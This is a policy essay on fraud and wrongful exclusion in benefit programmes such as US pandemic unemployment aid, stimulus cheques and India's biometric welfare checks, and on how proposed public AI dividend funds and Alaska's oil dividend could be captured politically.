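Fifty-three agencies run US unemployment insurance, one for each state plus Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In March 2020 Congress added several temporary programmes, including Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered self-employed and gig workers, who had not previously qualified. They often had no employer who could confirm that they had lost work, so the law let them certify their own eligibility, at first without proof of past income. Congress began to require documents at the end of 2020.

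A thief could therefore use a real person's name and Social Security number to claim that the person had lost work, and give a bank account for the payments. *Unemployment Insurance* (Dodaro 2023), testimony to Congress by the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also describes people who invented identities, claimed in several states at once or claimed from prison, and officials who misused their posts.

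A federal supplement added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July 2020. A false claim that began in early April brought in about $10,000 from the supplement by then, and the thief could try the same Social Security number in other states. Because these were fixed grants, only the cost of the identities and the risk of detection limited how many claims a thief would make.

GAO, which audits federal spending, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud totalled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. It examined a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and modelled the rest. The Department of Labor replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and criticised the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as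 $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

The states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent payments by May 2023 and recovered $1.2 billion. That total is surely too low, since some states reported no payments to impostors when the risk was highest. GAO's range is a better guide to the scale of the fraud, but it depends on judgements about which sampled payments were fraudulent.

A suspicious pattern is weak evidence here, as it is on a blockchain. The Department of Labor's inspector general flagged $45.6 billion of benefits because the claimants' Social Security numbers had been used in several states, belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, or were linked to suspicious email accounts. Multistate claims made up $29 billion of this. *COVID-19* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that auditors tested 181 of the multistate claimants, who had received $1.6 million,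 and that the states confirmed 25% of the money as fraudulent.

A second test covered 160 claimants whose numbers matched those of federal prisoners. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2026), states confirmed 20% of the money paid to these claimants as fraudulent, and only one claimant's fraud involved a prisoner's number. Neither test's percentage applies to the full $45.6 billion, because the auditors picked states with high payouts per flagged claimant and relied on the states' investigations, which may have missed fraud.

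### Checks that came late

GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) asked states when they started using various checks in the new programme. Forty-seven states and Washington DC replied. The table shows the percentage that used each check by a given month and in the month when its use was highest.

| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-issued identity document | 35% | 58% | 85% |
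| Identity verification by an outside company | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Internet address of the applicant | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analysis to find suspicious claims | 44% | 58% | 92% |
| Shared database for comparing claims across states | 48% | 63% | 83% |

So almost two-thirds of the states were paying claims in the first month without checking an identity document. Investigators later found cases where hundreds of false claims came from a single internet address, a pattern half the states weren't looking for in April. The figures may overstate how much the states checked, because GAO did not verify their answers or ask whether each check covered every claim.

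Some states also applied new checks only to new claims. A thief whose claim got through in April could keep collecting after the state tightened its rules, for up to 79 weeks by the programme's end. This is the lasting identity problem again, and the remedy is again to check existing recipients as well as new applicants.

Fraud attempts have continued since the emergency ended. *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) surveyed the 53 agencies early in the year and got valid answers from 34. Identity theft was still the most common kind of fraud. Many states said they now catch most suspected fraud before paying, but staff have to review each flagged claim by hand, so genuine claimants wait where agencies are short of staff.

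### Cheques sent from existing records

For the three rounds of stimulus payments, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly used tax returns and benefit records to work out what each household was due, then sent the money without waiting for people to apply. The first round reached nearly 162 million people, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and the third, worth up to $1,400 a person, reached 167.4 million.

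An early check by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that about 98% of first-round payment amounts were correct (van den Berg, 2020, *IRS Calculated 98% Of Virus Payments Correctly, TIGTA Says*). But by July 2020 the IRS had also made 4.45 million doubtful payments worth $5.5 billion, including 2.17 million to people who had died.

By the third round the IRS had largely stopped paying dead people, presumably by checking death records first. TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022) counted only 9,592 such payments. It found 1.2 million doubtful payments in all, worth $1.9 billion, or about 0.5% of the $408 billion sent. The IRS disputes some of these, saying it followed the formula in the law.

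Most of the remaining errors involved families. About 60% of the doubtful payments involved dependants or people who had changed how they filed their taxes, for instance after a divorce. More than 360,000 went to people who had filed their own return but were also claimed as someone else's dependant. One child's identification number appeared on 22 returns. Paying each adult individually would avoid many of these mistakes, though someone would still have to collect the children's payments.

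Thieves did try to get into the records by filing false tax returns. According to TIGTA figures quoted by the campaign group FairTax in *IRS is trying to catch stimulus payment fraud*, the IRS had pulled out 457,325 questionable returns by November 2020 and judged 38,273 of them to be fraudulent claims for the payment. Even if many more went undetected, the number would be small compared with the 160 million recipients.

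The IRS usually had an address or bank account on file, so a thief with somebody's Social Security number had to file a false return before diverting any money. Eligibility was also easier to check, because the IRS had records of last year's income, while no record showed whether a self-employed driver had lost work last week. Good records explain only part of the difference. Thieves also had less reason to try, because a stolen identity was worth at most about $1,400 in the third round, compared with many thousands of dollars in unemployment benefits.

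The accuracy rates also leave out people who got nothing. TIGTA found 644,705 apparently eligible people who had missed third-round payments totaling $1.6 billion. Many were parents without Social Security numbers who filed with another taxpayer number and whose children qualified. People who had missed the first two payments could claim the money as a tax credit, and the IRS said it processed 99.3% of those claims correctly. But according to Accounting Today's *IRS sent over $800M in potentially improper recovery rebate payments*, about 10 million potentially eligible people had not received the credit by May 2021. The IRS declined to take steps to make sure they did.

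The IRS generally could not take back third-round stimulus payments it had sent by mistake. Auditors were still finding errors in 2026, when TIGTA's *Recovery Rebate Credit Payments Were Issued to 300,000 Ineligible Taxpayers* examined the later credit for people who had missed the third round. Ineligible taxpayers received $447.8 million through that credit, according to Accounting Today's *IRS sent $447.8M in RRC payments to ineligible taxpayers*.

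### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

In many countries, the people who hand out a benefit steal more of it than impostors do. Two large randomised trials in India tested whether biometric checks could prevent this theft. Both measured "leakage", the gap between what the government paid out and what households received.

For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the government of Andhra Pradesh to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, introduced Smartcards. The cards used fingerprints to confirm who was collecting wages from a public works programme or a state pension. Before Smartcards, local officials could report work that nobody had done and keep the wages.

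After two years the new system handled only about half of the payments, yet leakage had fallen by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, in the works programme and by 47% in the pension programme. Government spending did not change, so the money no longer lost to leakage went to recipients, and households' earnings from the works programme rose by 24%.

Genuine recipients didn't lose access. The share of households that worked on the programme rose by 7.1 percentage points, probably because officials could no longer report fake work and had to provide real work. Workers also got their wages 6 to 10 days sooner. About nine in ten recipients who had used the Smartcard system preferred it.

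The trial introduced fingerprint cards and also moved payments to locally hired bank staff in the villages. Everyone in the converted villages was paid faster, with or without a card, but leakage fell only for people who had one. This comparison wasn't randomised, so people with cards may have differed from those without in other ways, but it suggests that the fingerprints reduced the theft.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

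*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied a similar check on a different benefit. India sells grain to poor households through licensed ration shops at 80% to 90% below the market price, so a dealer can profit by selling the grain elsewhere. From August 2016, Jharkhand gave dealers machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, the national identity system. The study randomised the rollout across 132 subdistricts, 87 of which got the machines early, and surveyed a panel of 3,840 recipient households.

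The fingerprint machines alone did not reduce leakage. In areas without them, 20% of the grain's value was going missing, but at most 3% of listed households were "ghosts" that didn't exist. Most households that got nothing in a given month were real but couldn't collect their grain. Fingerprint checks exclude ghosts, but a dealer can still scan a real customer's finger and hand over too little grain, and some customers did sign for more than they received.

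The change raised recipients' cost of collecting a ration, including lost time, by 17%, partly because wasted trips doubled. The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people, though the statistical evidence for this average effect is fairly weak. The harm fell mainly on the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and they tended to be poorer and less educated.

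In July 2017 the state began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer needed 100 kg a month and had given out 70 kg, the state assumed that 30 kg remained and sent only 70 kg. It counted leftover grain from every month since the dealer's machine arrived. A dealer who had sold off 30 kg a month for eleven months had 330 kg in stock according to the records, so the state sent nothing, and customers found the shop empty.

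Where dealers had used the machines for eleven months, the value of grain sent out fell by 37%. About two-thirds of the drop came from reduced leakage, and the rest was food that recipients would otherwise have received. In areas with only two months of records, the value fell by 19%, and about a fifth of that drop was food recipients would otherwise have received. In the first month, about 1.7 million more people than before got no rations. The state suspended the policy after four months and brought it back the following year.

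The evidence for this second stage is weaker because the stage began everywhere at once. The researchers compared grain with goods the policy didn't cover, such as sugar and salt, and compared areas with long records to areas with short ones. From the second comparison, they estimate that starting every dealer's record at zero would have removed 77% of the leakage without hurting recipients. This is an extrapolation, since no area started at zero.

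### Why the results differ

*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) attributes the difference mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, so it introduced the cards over several years, kept them optional during that time, and let trusted local officials approve payments when a fingerprint failed. Jharkhand wanted to save money and put machines in over 90% of the treated shops within six months. When a fingerprint failed there, the backup was a code sent by text message, which was no use to people without a phone.

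They doubt that better administration or better technology explains the gap. Jharkhand scores much lower on measures of governance, yet it carried out its reform faster and more completely. Its online and offline machines gave similar results.

The kind of theft probably mattered too. In Andhra Pradesh, officials were claiming wages in workers' names, and the new system paid the workers without going through those officials. In Jharkhand, the dealer still handed over the grain. Two trials in different programmes are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

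Neither government could judge its reform from the complaints it received. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who had lost illicit income reported so many faults that the state's leaders nearly scrapped the cards. In Jharkhand, officials thought activists were exaggerating the harm, but it turned out to be large. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only because they had asked households what they received and compared the answers with official records.

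### Paying false claims or refusing true ones

Suppose a government offers $1,000 to each of 300 million people, and fraudsters submit 15 million false claims. A loose check catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly refuses 0.5% of real people. A strict check catches 98% and wrongly refuses 3%. These numbers are invented, but the strict check refuses an extra 2.5% of real people, which is close to the effect of Jharkhand's machines.

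| Check | False claims paid | Real people refused | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3 million | 1.5 million | $301.5 billion |
| Strict | 0.3 million | 9 million | $291.3 billion |
| Strict, with human review of every refusal | 1 million | 0.9 million | $300.1 billion |

Switching from the loose check to the strict one stops 2.7 million false payments but turns away 7.5 million more genuine claimants. The strict check is better only if paying a fraudster is nearly three times as bad as refusing a genuine claimant.

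The government's accounts would show only that spending fell by $10.2 billion. An official who counted the whole drop as prevented fraud would be wrong about nearly three-quarters of it. Indian officials have made this kind of claim, citing lower spending as proof of lower leakage.

The answer depends on the number of false claims. If the loose check attracted more than about 42 million, the strict check would stop more false payments than real ones. Pandemic unemployment benefits showed how quickly false claims can multiply when checks are weak and payments are large. The strict check also deters thieves, because they need 50 attempts on average for each success instead of five.

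Human review changes the result more than the choice of threshold does. The last row shows what happens if everyone who is refused asks for a review, and reviewers approve 90% of the real people and 5% of the fraudsters. Fewer real people would be refused and fewer fraudsters paid than under the loose check. But reviewing all 23.7 million cases at half an hour each would occupy about 6,600 full-time staff for a year. If only half of the real people who were refused asked for a review, about 5 million would still go without the payout.

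False claims do more harm in a universal payout than this arithmetic implies, because everyone whose identity a thief could steal is entitled to the money. Most people whose identities thieves used to claim unemployment benefits were probably not owed any. If a thief claims a universal payout first, the government must either refuse the real person or pay twice. On the other hand, a complete official list limits claims to one per person, a limit that no airdrop has had.

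### AI-made documents and faces

Evermore and Parker surveyed state agencies, which named artificial intelligence among fraudsters' new tactics, along with software that files claims automatically and attempts to bypass identity checks. The survey's early findings don't count forged documents or faces, so we can't tell from them how much AI has added to losses.

AI helps fraudsters most when a check examines only what the applicant submits, such as a photograph of a driving licence and a selfie. It helps them less when the agency compares the licence number with the issuer's records and pays into an account it already has on file. The stimulus payments had much of this protection, while many states began Pandemic Unemployment Assistance with neither kind of check.

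Stricter face checks could cause more wrongful refusals. In India, mothers must now pass an Aadhaar face check to collect food for themselves and their young children. Tyagi's article for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes cases in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka where the system didn't match a mother's current face to her old photograph and her child lost the benefit. Unless the agency limits the number of attempts, a fraudster with image software can keep adjusting a fake until it passes, which a mother whose face has changed can't do.

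In testimony to the House of Representatives, Evermore argued that states need fraud checks accurate enough to stay in place when claims surge in a downturn, whether or not AI causes the job losses. Otherwise a state may have to switch off its checks to clear a backlog, as many did in April 2020.

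## Could a public AI fund that pays dividends be captured?

People own a public fund's shares jointly, so nobody can sell their part, and the government can check claimants against its tax or social security records. The remaining weak point is control over how the fund votes its shares and how much of its money reaches the public.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. A formula in state law set the amount until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend. Politicians have decided the amount every year since, and in 2026 they set it at $1,000, well below what the formula would have paid.

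### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would create a government-owned investment fund, financed by a one-time tax that AI companies pay in their own stock. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would hand over half of its equity. Smaller companies would owe the tax once they reached that size.

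The tax would apply to data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. As Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the separated companies could not share directors, and the AI company could not lend to the other company or own part of it.

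Companies would have good reason to lobby over these definitions. A firm that sells an AI model would owe the tax only if training the model took more than a set amount of computing power, and the commerce secretary would adjust that threshold every year. A secretary who raised it could spare a growing company from giving up half its stock. A company that refused to pay would still owe the stock, plus a $1 million penalty that is trivial for a firm worth hundreds of billions.

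Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, gives the value in the title as an estimate at current share prices. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

The US has about 340 million people, so an equal split gives each of them $1,029.

That figure requires the whole 5% to go to individuals and the fund to receive $350 billion in cash. But the bill would also allow spending on "other measures" such as housing, health care and education. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from AI companies' dividends. A company pays the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so for the public's half to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700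 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not making a profit when Sanders introduced the bill, as Munis (2026) notes in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had been given. That is true of the government's accounts, but people who relied on the $1,000 a year would lose it if the dividends stopped.

### Voluntary stakes and a British fund

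OpenAI published a looser plan in April 2026. Its Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, and could pay the returns directly to them. The fund could invest in a broad mix of companies, including ones that merely use AI. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI did not say where the money would come from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. A fund that kept every share would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years.

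OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), but its talks with the government have been more concrete. Reuters' *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. According to Quartz (2026), Altman's wider plan would have Anthropic, Google, Meta and others each put 5% of their shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, and might require an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta had not indicated they would take part.

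The table shows how much such stakes would pay each person per year. The figures are based on a total value of $14 trillion for the companies in Sanders's plan, since a half stake in them is worth $7 trillion, and $850 billion for OpenAI, its approximate value in June.

| Public stake | Value | Payment if companies pay 5% of their value in dividends | Payment if they pay 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the large AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,029 | $206 |
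| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $103 | $21 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.5 billion | $6.25 | $1.25 |

President Trump has also shown interest. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in June that officials were discussing how companies might voluntarily give up shares, with a dividend to all households as one possible use of the returns. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into personal accounts. Anthropic and the White House said they had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

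None of these plans had taken effect by early December 2026. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In an interview published on 1 October, a reporter asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the AI labs, and he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute notes in Leddy's article that a president cannot create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

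The British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). He would expand an existing state fund so that it collects a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company. Grid connections are one example. Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033, and another 315 data-centre projects have applied for connections, so a company might well give up some equity to connect sooner.

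Byrne's fund would be more like the oil funds than Sanders's would. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Byrne would sell something the state controls, but officials would then have a financial reason to put data centres ahead of housing or factories in the queue for the grid. Byrne's plan is so far one MP's suggestion.

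### Fake claims and resale

Any of these funds would need a list of eligible people. Sanders's office talks about paying everyone in America and OpenAI about paying every citizen, a difference of millions of people. For either, the government could use the records it used to send stimulus cheques. Those payments were the right amount for nearly everyone they reached, but they missed some people entirely.

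Alaska makes people apply for its dividend every year. To get the 2026 payment, a person had to have lived in the state for all of 2025 and intend to stay indefinitely (方, 2026, *阿拉斯加州將向居民發放 1200 美元現金 能源補助納入其中*). Only certain reasons excuse an absence of more than 180 days. If a name or Social Security number doesn't match federal records, the state sends 24% of the payment to the tax agency.

Alaskans must apply for their dividend every year, which keeps a stolen identity from collecting indefinitely. According to an FBI announcement carried by Newsroom America, a Philadelphia man used stolen identities to apply for the 2022 dividend while hiding his location. Reviewers stopped $22,988 of claims, equal to seven dividends at that year's $3,284, and he was sentenced to a year and a half in prison. Few thieves seem to find this fraud worth the risk, though one case can't show how many succeed.

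Residency is harder to verify than identity. Records can show that a claimant exists and is alive, but not whether she intends to stay. A national fund would have less trouble with this, since far fewer Americans move abroad than between states.

Requiring people to apply every year also excludes some of them. Alaska accepts no applications after 31 March, except from disabled people and soldiers in dangerous areas. Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive the 2026 dividend, in a state of about 740,000. Many of the others had presumably arrived too recently or moved away, but some must have missed the deadline.

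Recipients could hardly resell their claims to the fund's dividends. Someone who spends this year's payment still has the same claim next year, unlike someone who sold 400 UNI in 2020. Creditors could still take some of the money. Alaska, for example, lets them seize dividends to collect debts. People might also borrow against future payments on bad terms, which a law could prevent by making such contracts unenforceable.

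Sanders's bill would also bar the fund itself from selling its shares. That would prevent a friendly administration from passing them to insiders at a low price. But the fund could never spread its money beyond AI, and the public's dividend would fall if the AI companies did badly.

### Who would vote the shares?

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides the chair and vice chair, there would be one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. No party could hold more than four seats.

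Four commissioners who agreed could therefore direct half the votes at every large AI company. Half is enough to block any ordinary motion and would usually be enough to pass one. If the other shareholders voted the usual 70% of their shares, the commission would cast 50 of every 85 votes, or 59%. According to the summary, companies must hand over equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding. This appears to mean half of each class of share, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would lose that control too.

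Sanders regards this power as the main point of the bill. He told reporters that the commissioners' decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". The comparison is fair, because a few unelected founders and investors already control these companies. Voters could at least punish the president and senators who chose the commissioners, but they would also be judging them on many other issues. The bill would also put under one commission power that is now spread across several rival companies, so a party that captured four seats would gain influence over all of them.

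The appointment process could help someone capture the fund. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could fill four seats with loyalists and choose weak members of the other party for the rest. The summary contains no rule about when a president may dismiss a commissioner. Such rules matter because firings had left the election commission with no members, according to a Roll Call headline from the same summer.

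Companies could also influence the choice of commissioners. Sanders complained that AI firms "have a gun at our heads", because they can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who favour regulation. They would have more reason to spend if the senators they helped elect then confirmed the commissioners who vote half of each company's shares. The bill's strict conflict-of-interest standards should stop commissioners from holding AI stock or taking a company's money, but they would not stop a company from backing a senator who favours a particular nominee.

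The commission's instructions would make abuse hard to prove. Its members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and these goals often conflict. If the commission blocked a plan to replace workers with AI, and the fund lost a tenth of its value, each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103. The commissioners could cite worker welfare to defend blocking the plan, or solvency to defend allowing it. A commissioner who voted as a favour to a company or a party could therefore nearly always name a goal that the vote had served.

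### When the regulator owns part of the company

A government that owns shares in AI companies makes money when they do well, including when they do well because it regulates them lightly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government an interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. DeHaven makes the same objection more broadly, saying that the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told Reuters that such stakes shift the government's attention from the public interest to making its investment pay off, according to The Financial Express.

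How much a stake would change depends on its size. Suppose regulators delay a model and OpenAI's value falls by a tenth, from $850 billion to $765 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $42.5 billion. But the government already shares in company profits through the 21% corporate tax. If the $85 billion fall reflects lower profits after tax, the government would also lose future tax revenue worth about

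$85 billion × 0.21/0.79 ≈ $23 billion

By this rough estimate, a 5% stake would increase the government's existing financial interest by less than a fifth, while a 50% stake would nearly triple it.

Still, lost tax revenue is spread over many years and nobody can see it, while officials can quote the price of a stake. In June Trump told reporters that the government had made $50 billion on its stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026). By late September he put the gain at about $60 billion. His remarks show that he follows the stake's value, but not that the stake has changed how the government treats Intel. The US holds no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, so nobody can yet measure whether one would soften the government's regulation of them.

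The timing of OpenAI's offer has also raised suspicion. Tom's Hardware notes that news of it came days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. The delay may have made the offer more urgent, but it can't have prompted the idea, because OpenAI had published its fund proposal in April. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake well before Sanders announced his plan.

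Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a public fund as insurance. A government that owned part of them might protect them from regulation and Chinese competition, and help them if they failed to make a profit. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also warned against government stakes and said he was no fan of Sanders's bill, according to Fortune (2026). The bill bars using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could still use other money to rescue companies that paid every voter a dividend.

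Byrne sees that shared interest as an advantage. He cites a May poll by King's College London in which 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly. He argues that unless people receive part of the wealth, they will resist AI and Britain will miss out on the productivity gains. He may well be right about public opinion, but that also means a dividend could win the companies political support, and they would give up least for it if the payment were small and they kept control.

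### How Alaska's dividend became a budget item

Alaska's Permanent Fund is the closest precedent, and several of the new proposals cite it. A 1976 constitutional amendment required the state to save at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues in the fund. The state may invest this principal but can't spend it. The legislature created the dividend in 1980, and residents received the first payment in 1982.

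The formula in state law adds up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of it. Half of that goes to dividends, which eligible residents share equally:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (five years' net income) / (number of recipients)

If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500. Because the payment is based on the five-year total, one bad year does not eliminate it.

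In 2016 Alaska had a budget deficit of several billion dollars, and lawmakers could not agree on how to close it. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money due under the formula, so each resident received $1,022 and a family of four lost roughly $4,000. Walker called it the hardest decision he had made as governor and said it was necessary to protect future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

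One serving and two former legislators sued, claiming that the law required the fund's managers to provide nearly $1.4 billion for dividends whatever the governor did (Bohrer 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*). The case depended on a clause in Alaska's constitution that stops lawmakers from reserving revenue for one purpose in advance, so that each year's legislature can choose how to spend it. The 1976 amendment exempted the money going into the fund. The plaintiffs argued that the exemption also covered the income coming out, which would have made the dividend automatic.

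The state's supreme court unanimously disagreed, ruling in 2017 that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", according to iNFOnews. Senator Bill Wielechowski, one of the plaintiffs, said in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that a governor or the legislature could now ignore a law requiring the payments.

He was right about the legislature. Dividends have since ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, depending on that year's budget and politics. The 2026 dividend was $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy costs. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that lawmakers set the amount in an ordinary bill.

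The formula would have paid considerably more. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) gives the fund's net income as a record $8.2 billion for the latest fiscal year. Even if the fund had earned nothing in the previous four years, the formula would have given each of 600,000 people about $1,435. The fund did earn money over those years, so the true figure must be higher.

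The fund itself is healthy. It has grown to $91.9 billion, and in the same year it sent $3.8 billion to the state budget, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend freely. The 2026 payments to residents cost about $720 million including the energy money, or 19% of the $3.8 billion. If Congress spent the same share of a $350 billion payout on other things, the $1,029 per person would shrink to about $195. Alaska may be an extreme case, since it has no state income tax. But the federal government runs large deficits, and a new source of $350 billion a year would tempt Congress.

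It is debatable whether Alaska's dividend has been captured. The money that residents didn't receive went largely to public services, which many people use, and no small group pocketed it. Elected politicians made the decision openly. However, cutting an equal payment by $1,000 takes the same amount from a cleaner as from an oil executive, while an income tax would have taken more from the executive. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, similarly argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government makes life harder for middle- and lower-income families. He cites national figures showing that the richest fifth of households average about $10,200 a year in investment and property income, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth. For most Alaskans the dividend is therefore a large part of their income from owning things. High earners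 benefited more than others from cutting the dividend instead of taxing income, although they weren't the only ones who benefited.

### Rules that might protect a dividend

An automatic formula is the protection with the most evidence behind it, but that evidence shows that putting the formula in an ordinary law is not enough. Alaska's formula worked for more than three decades while the state had money to spare, then failed in its first severe budget crisis. Over the same period, the constitution protected the fund's principal, and the fund kept growing. Wielechowski proposed putting the dividend formula in the constitution too, which would require the legislature's approval and then a public vote.

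Sanders's bill offers even less protection than Alaska's formula did. According to Roll Call, it would only authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, so Congress would still have to vote for the money. A stronger version would provide the money permanently, as federal law does for Social Security benefits. A later Congress could repeal that, but it would have to do so openly. With a yearly vote, the payment can shrink just because lawmakers approve less.

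A formula can also require the fund to pay out more cash than it has. If AI companies were worth $14 trillion but paid almost no dividends, a fund that couldn't sell shares would not have the cash to pay out 5% of its value. Basing the payment on the cash the fund received over the past five years would avoid this, but the payment would probably start far below $1,000.

Independent trustees are worth having, but they would not have protected Alaska's dividend. Walker vetoed a transfer of cash from the fund's earnings account to the account that pays dividends (Anchorage Daily News, 2017), without interfering with the fund's investments. Trustees can protect a dividend only if they also have the legal power to pay out the money. Their independence would matter more for a fund like Sanders's, which votes its shares. The usual safeguards are long, overlapping terms and a rule against dismissal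 without cause, but there is little direct evidence of how well these would work for a fund that owned half of its country's AI industry.

Norway's oil fund, which manages more than $2 trillion, avoids much of the problem by investing only abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate most of what it owns. The fund also holds small stakes in thousands of companies and may not own more than a tenth of any one. An American fund could hold similarly small stakes, and OpenAI's plan for a diversified fund goes some way towards this. But if the fund invested in the leading American AI companies, the US government would still be regulating companies it partly owned.

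Limits on voting would reduce what anyone could gain by capturing the fund. The government could take shares without votes, or promise to vote with a company's management, as it did, with some exceptions, when it took its Intel stake. The Financial Express describes a proposal by law professors for a tax paid in stock that would give the government no control. These limits address political interference, but the government would still profit when the company did. Chilson's warning was about repeating the Intel deal, which included such a promise.

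Non-voting shares would defeat Sanders's purpose, which is to let the public "stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments. Congress could instead pursue that aim through safety laws and leave the fund to collect money. Laws would be harder to reverse, because changing them requires a vote in Congress, while four commissioners could reverse the fund's position in an afternoon. But Sanders could reply that Congress has had years to pass such laws and that companies spend heavily to prevent them.

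A dividend doesn't require the public to own shares. Roll Call reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. There would be no shares to vote and no commission to capture, and tax revenue would not depend on companies choosing to pay dividends. Companies would still lobby over the tax rate, and Congress could still spend the money on something else, as Alaska's lawmakers have done.

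## Could AI shares or computing credits given to individuals be captured?

Yes. People can sell shares or credits they own individually, so buyers could capture them in a way that isn't possible with a jointly owned fund. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state-owned firms and let them sell the vouchers at once. Many did, but most of the shares went to the firms' own managers and workers through separate privileges. The American accounts of 2026 prevent early sales by locking the money away until adulthood. Their main weakness so far is that many families never collect the money.

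### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian citizen, including children, could collect one voucher for a 25-rouble fee. About 144 million people did, nearly the whole population. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, roughly $25 to $40 at that month's exchange rates. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, promised that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

Russia's vouchers carried no name, and holders could bid them for shares at auction, hand them to an investment fund or sell them to anyone for cash. Dealers bought them in the street at prices from about $5 in 1993 to about $20 in 1994. Even at $20 each, all 144 million were worth only $2.9 billion. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who all worked on the programme, calculate that the auctions valued all of Russian industry at under $12 billion.

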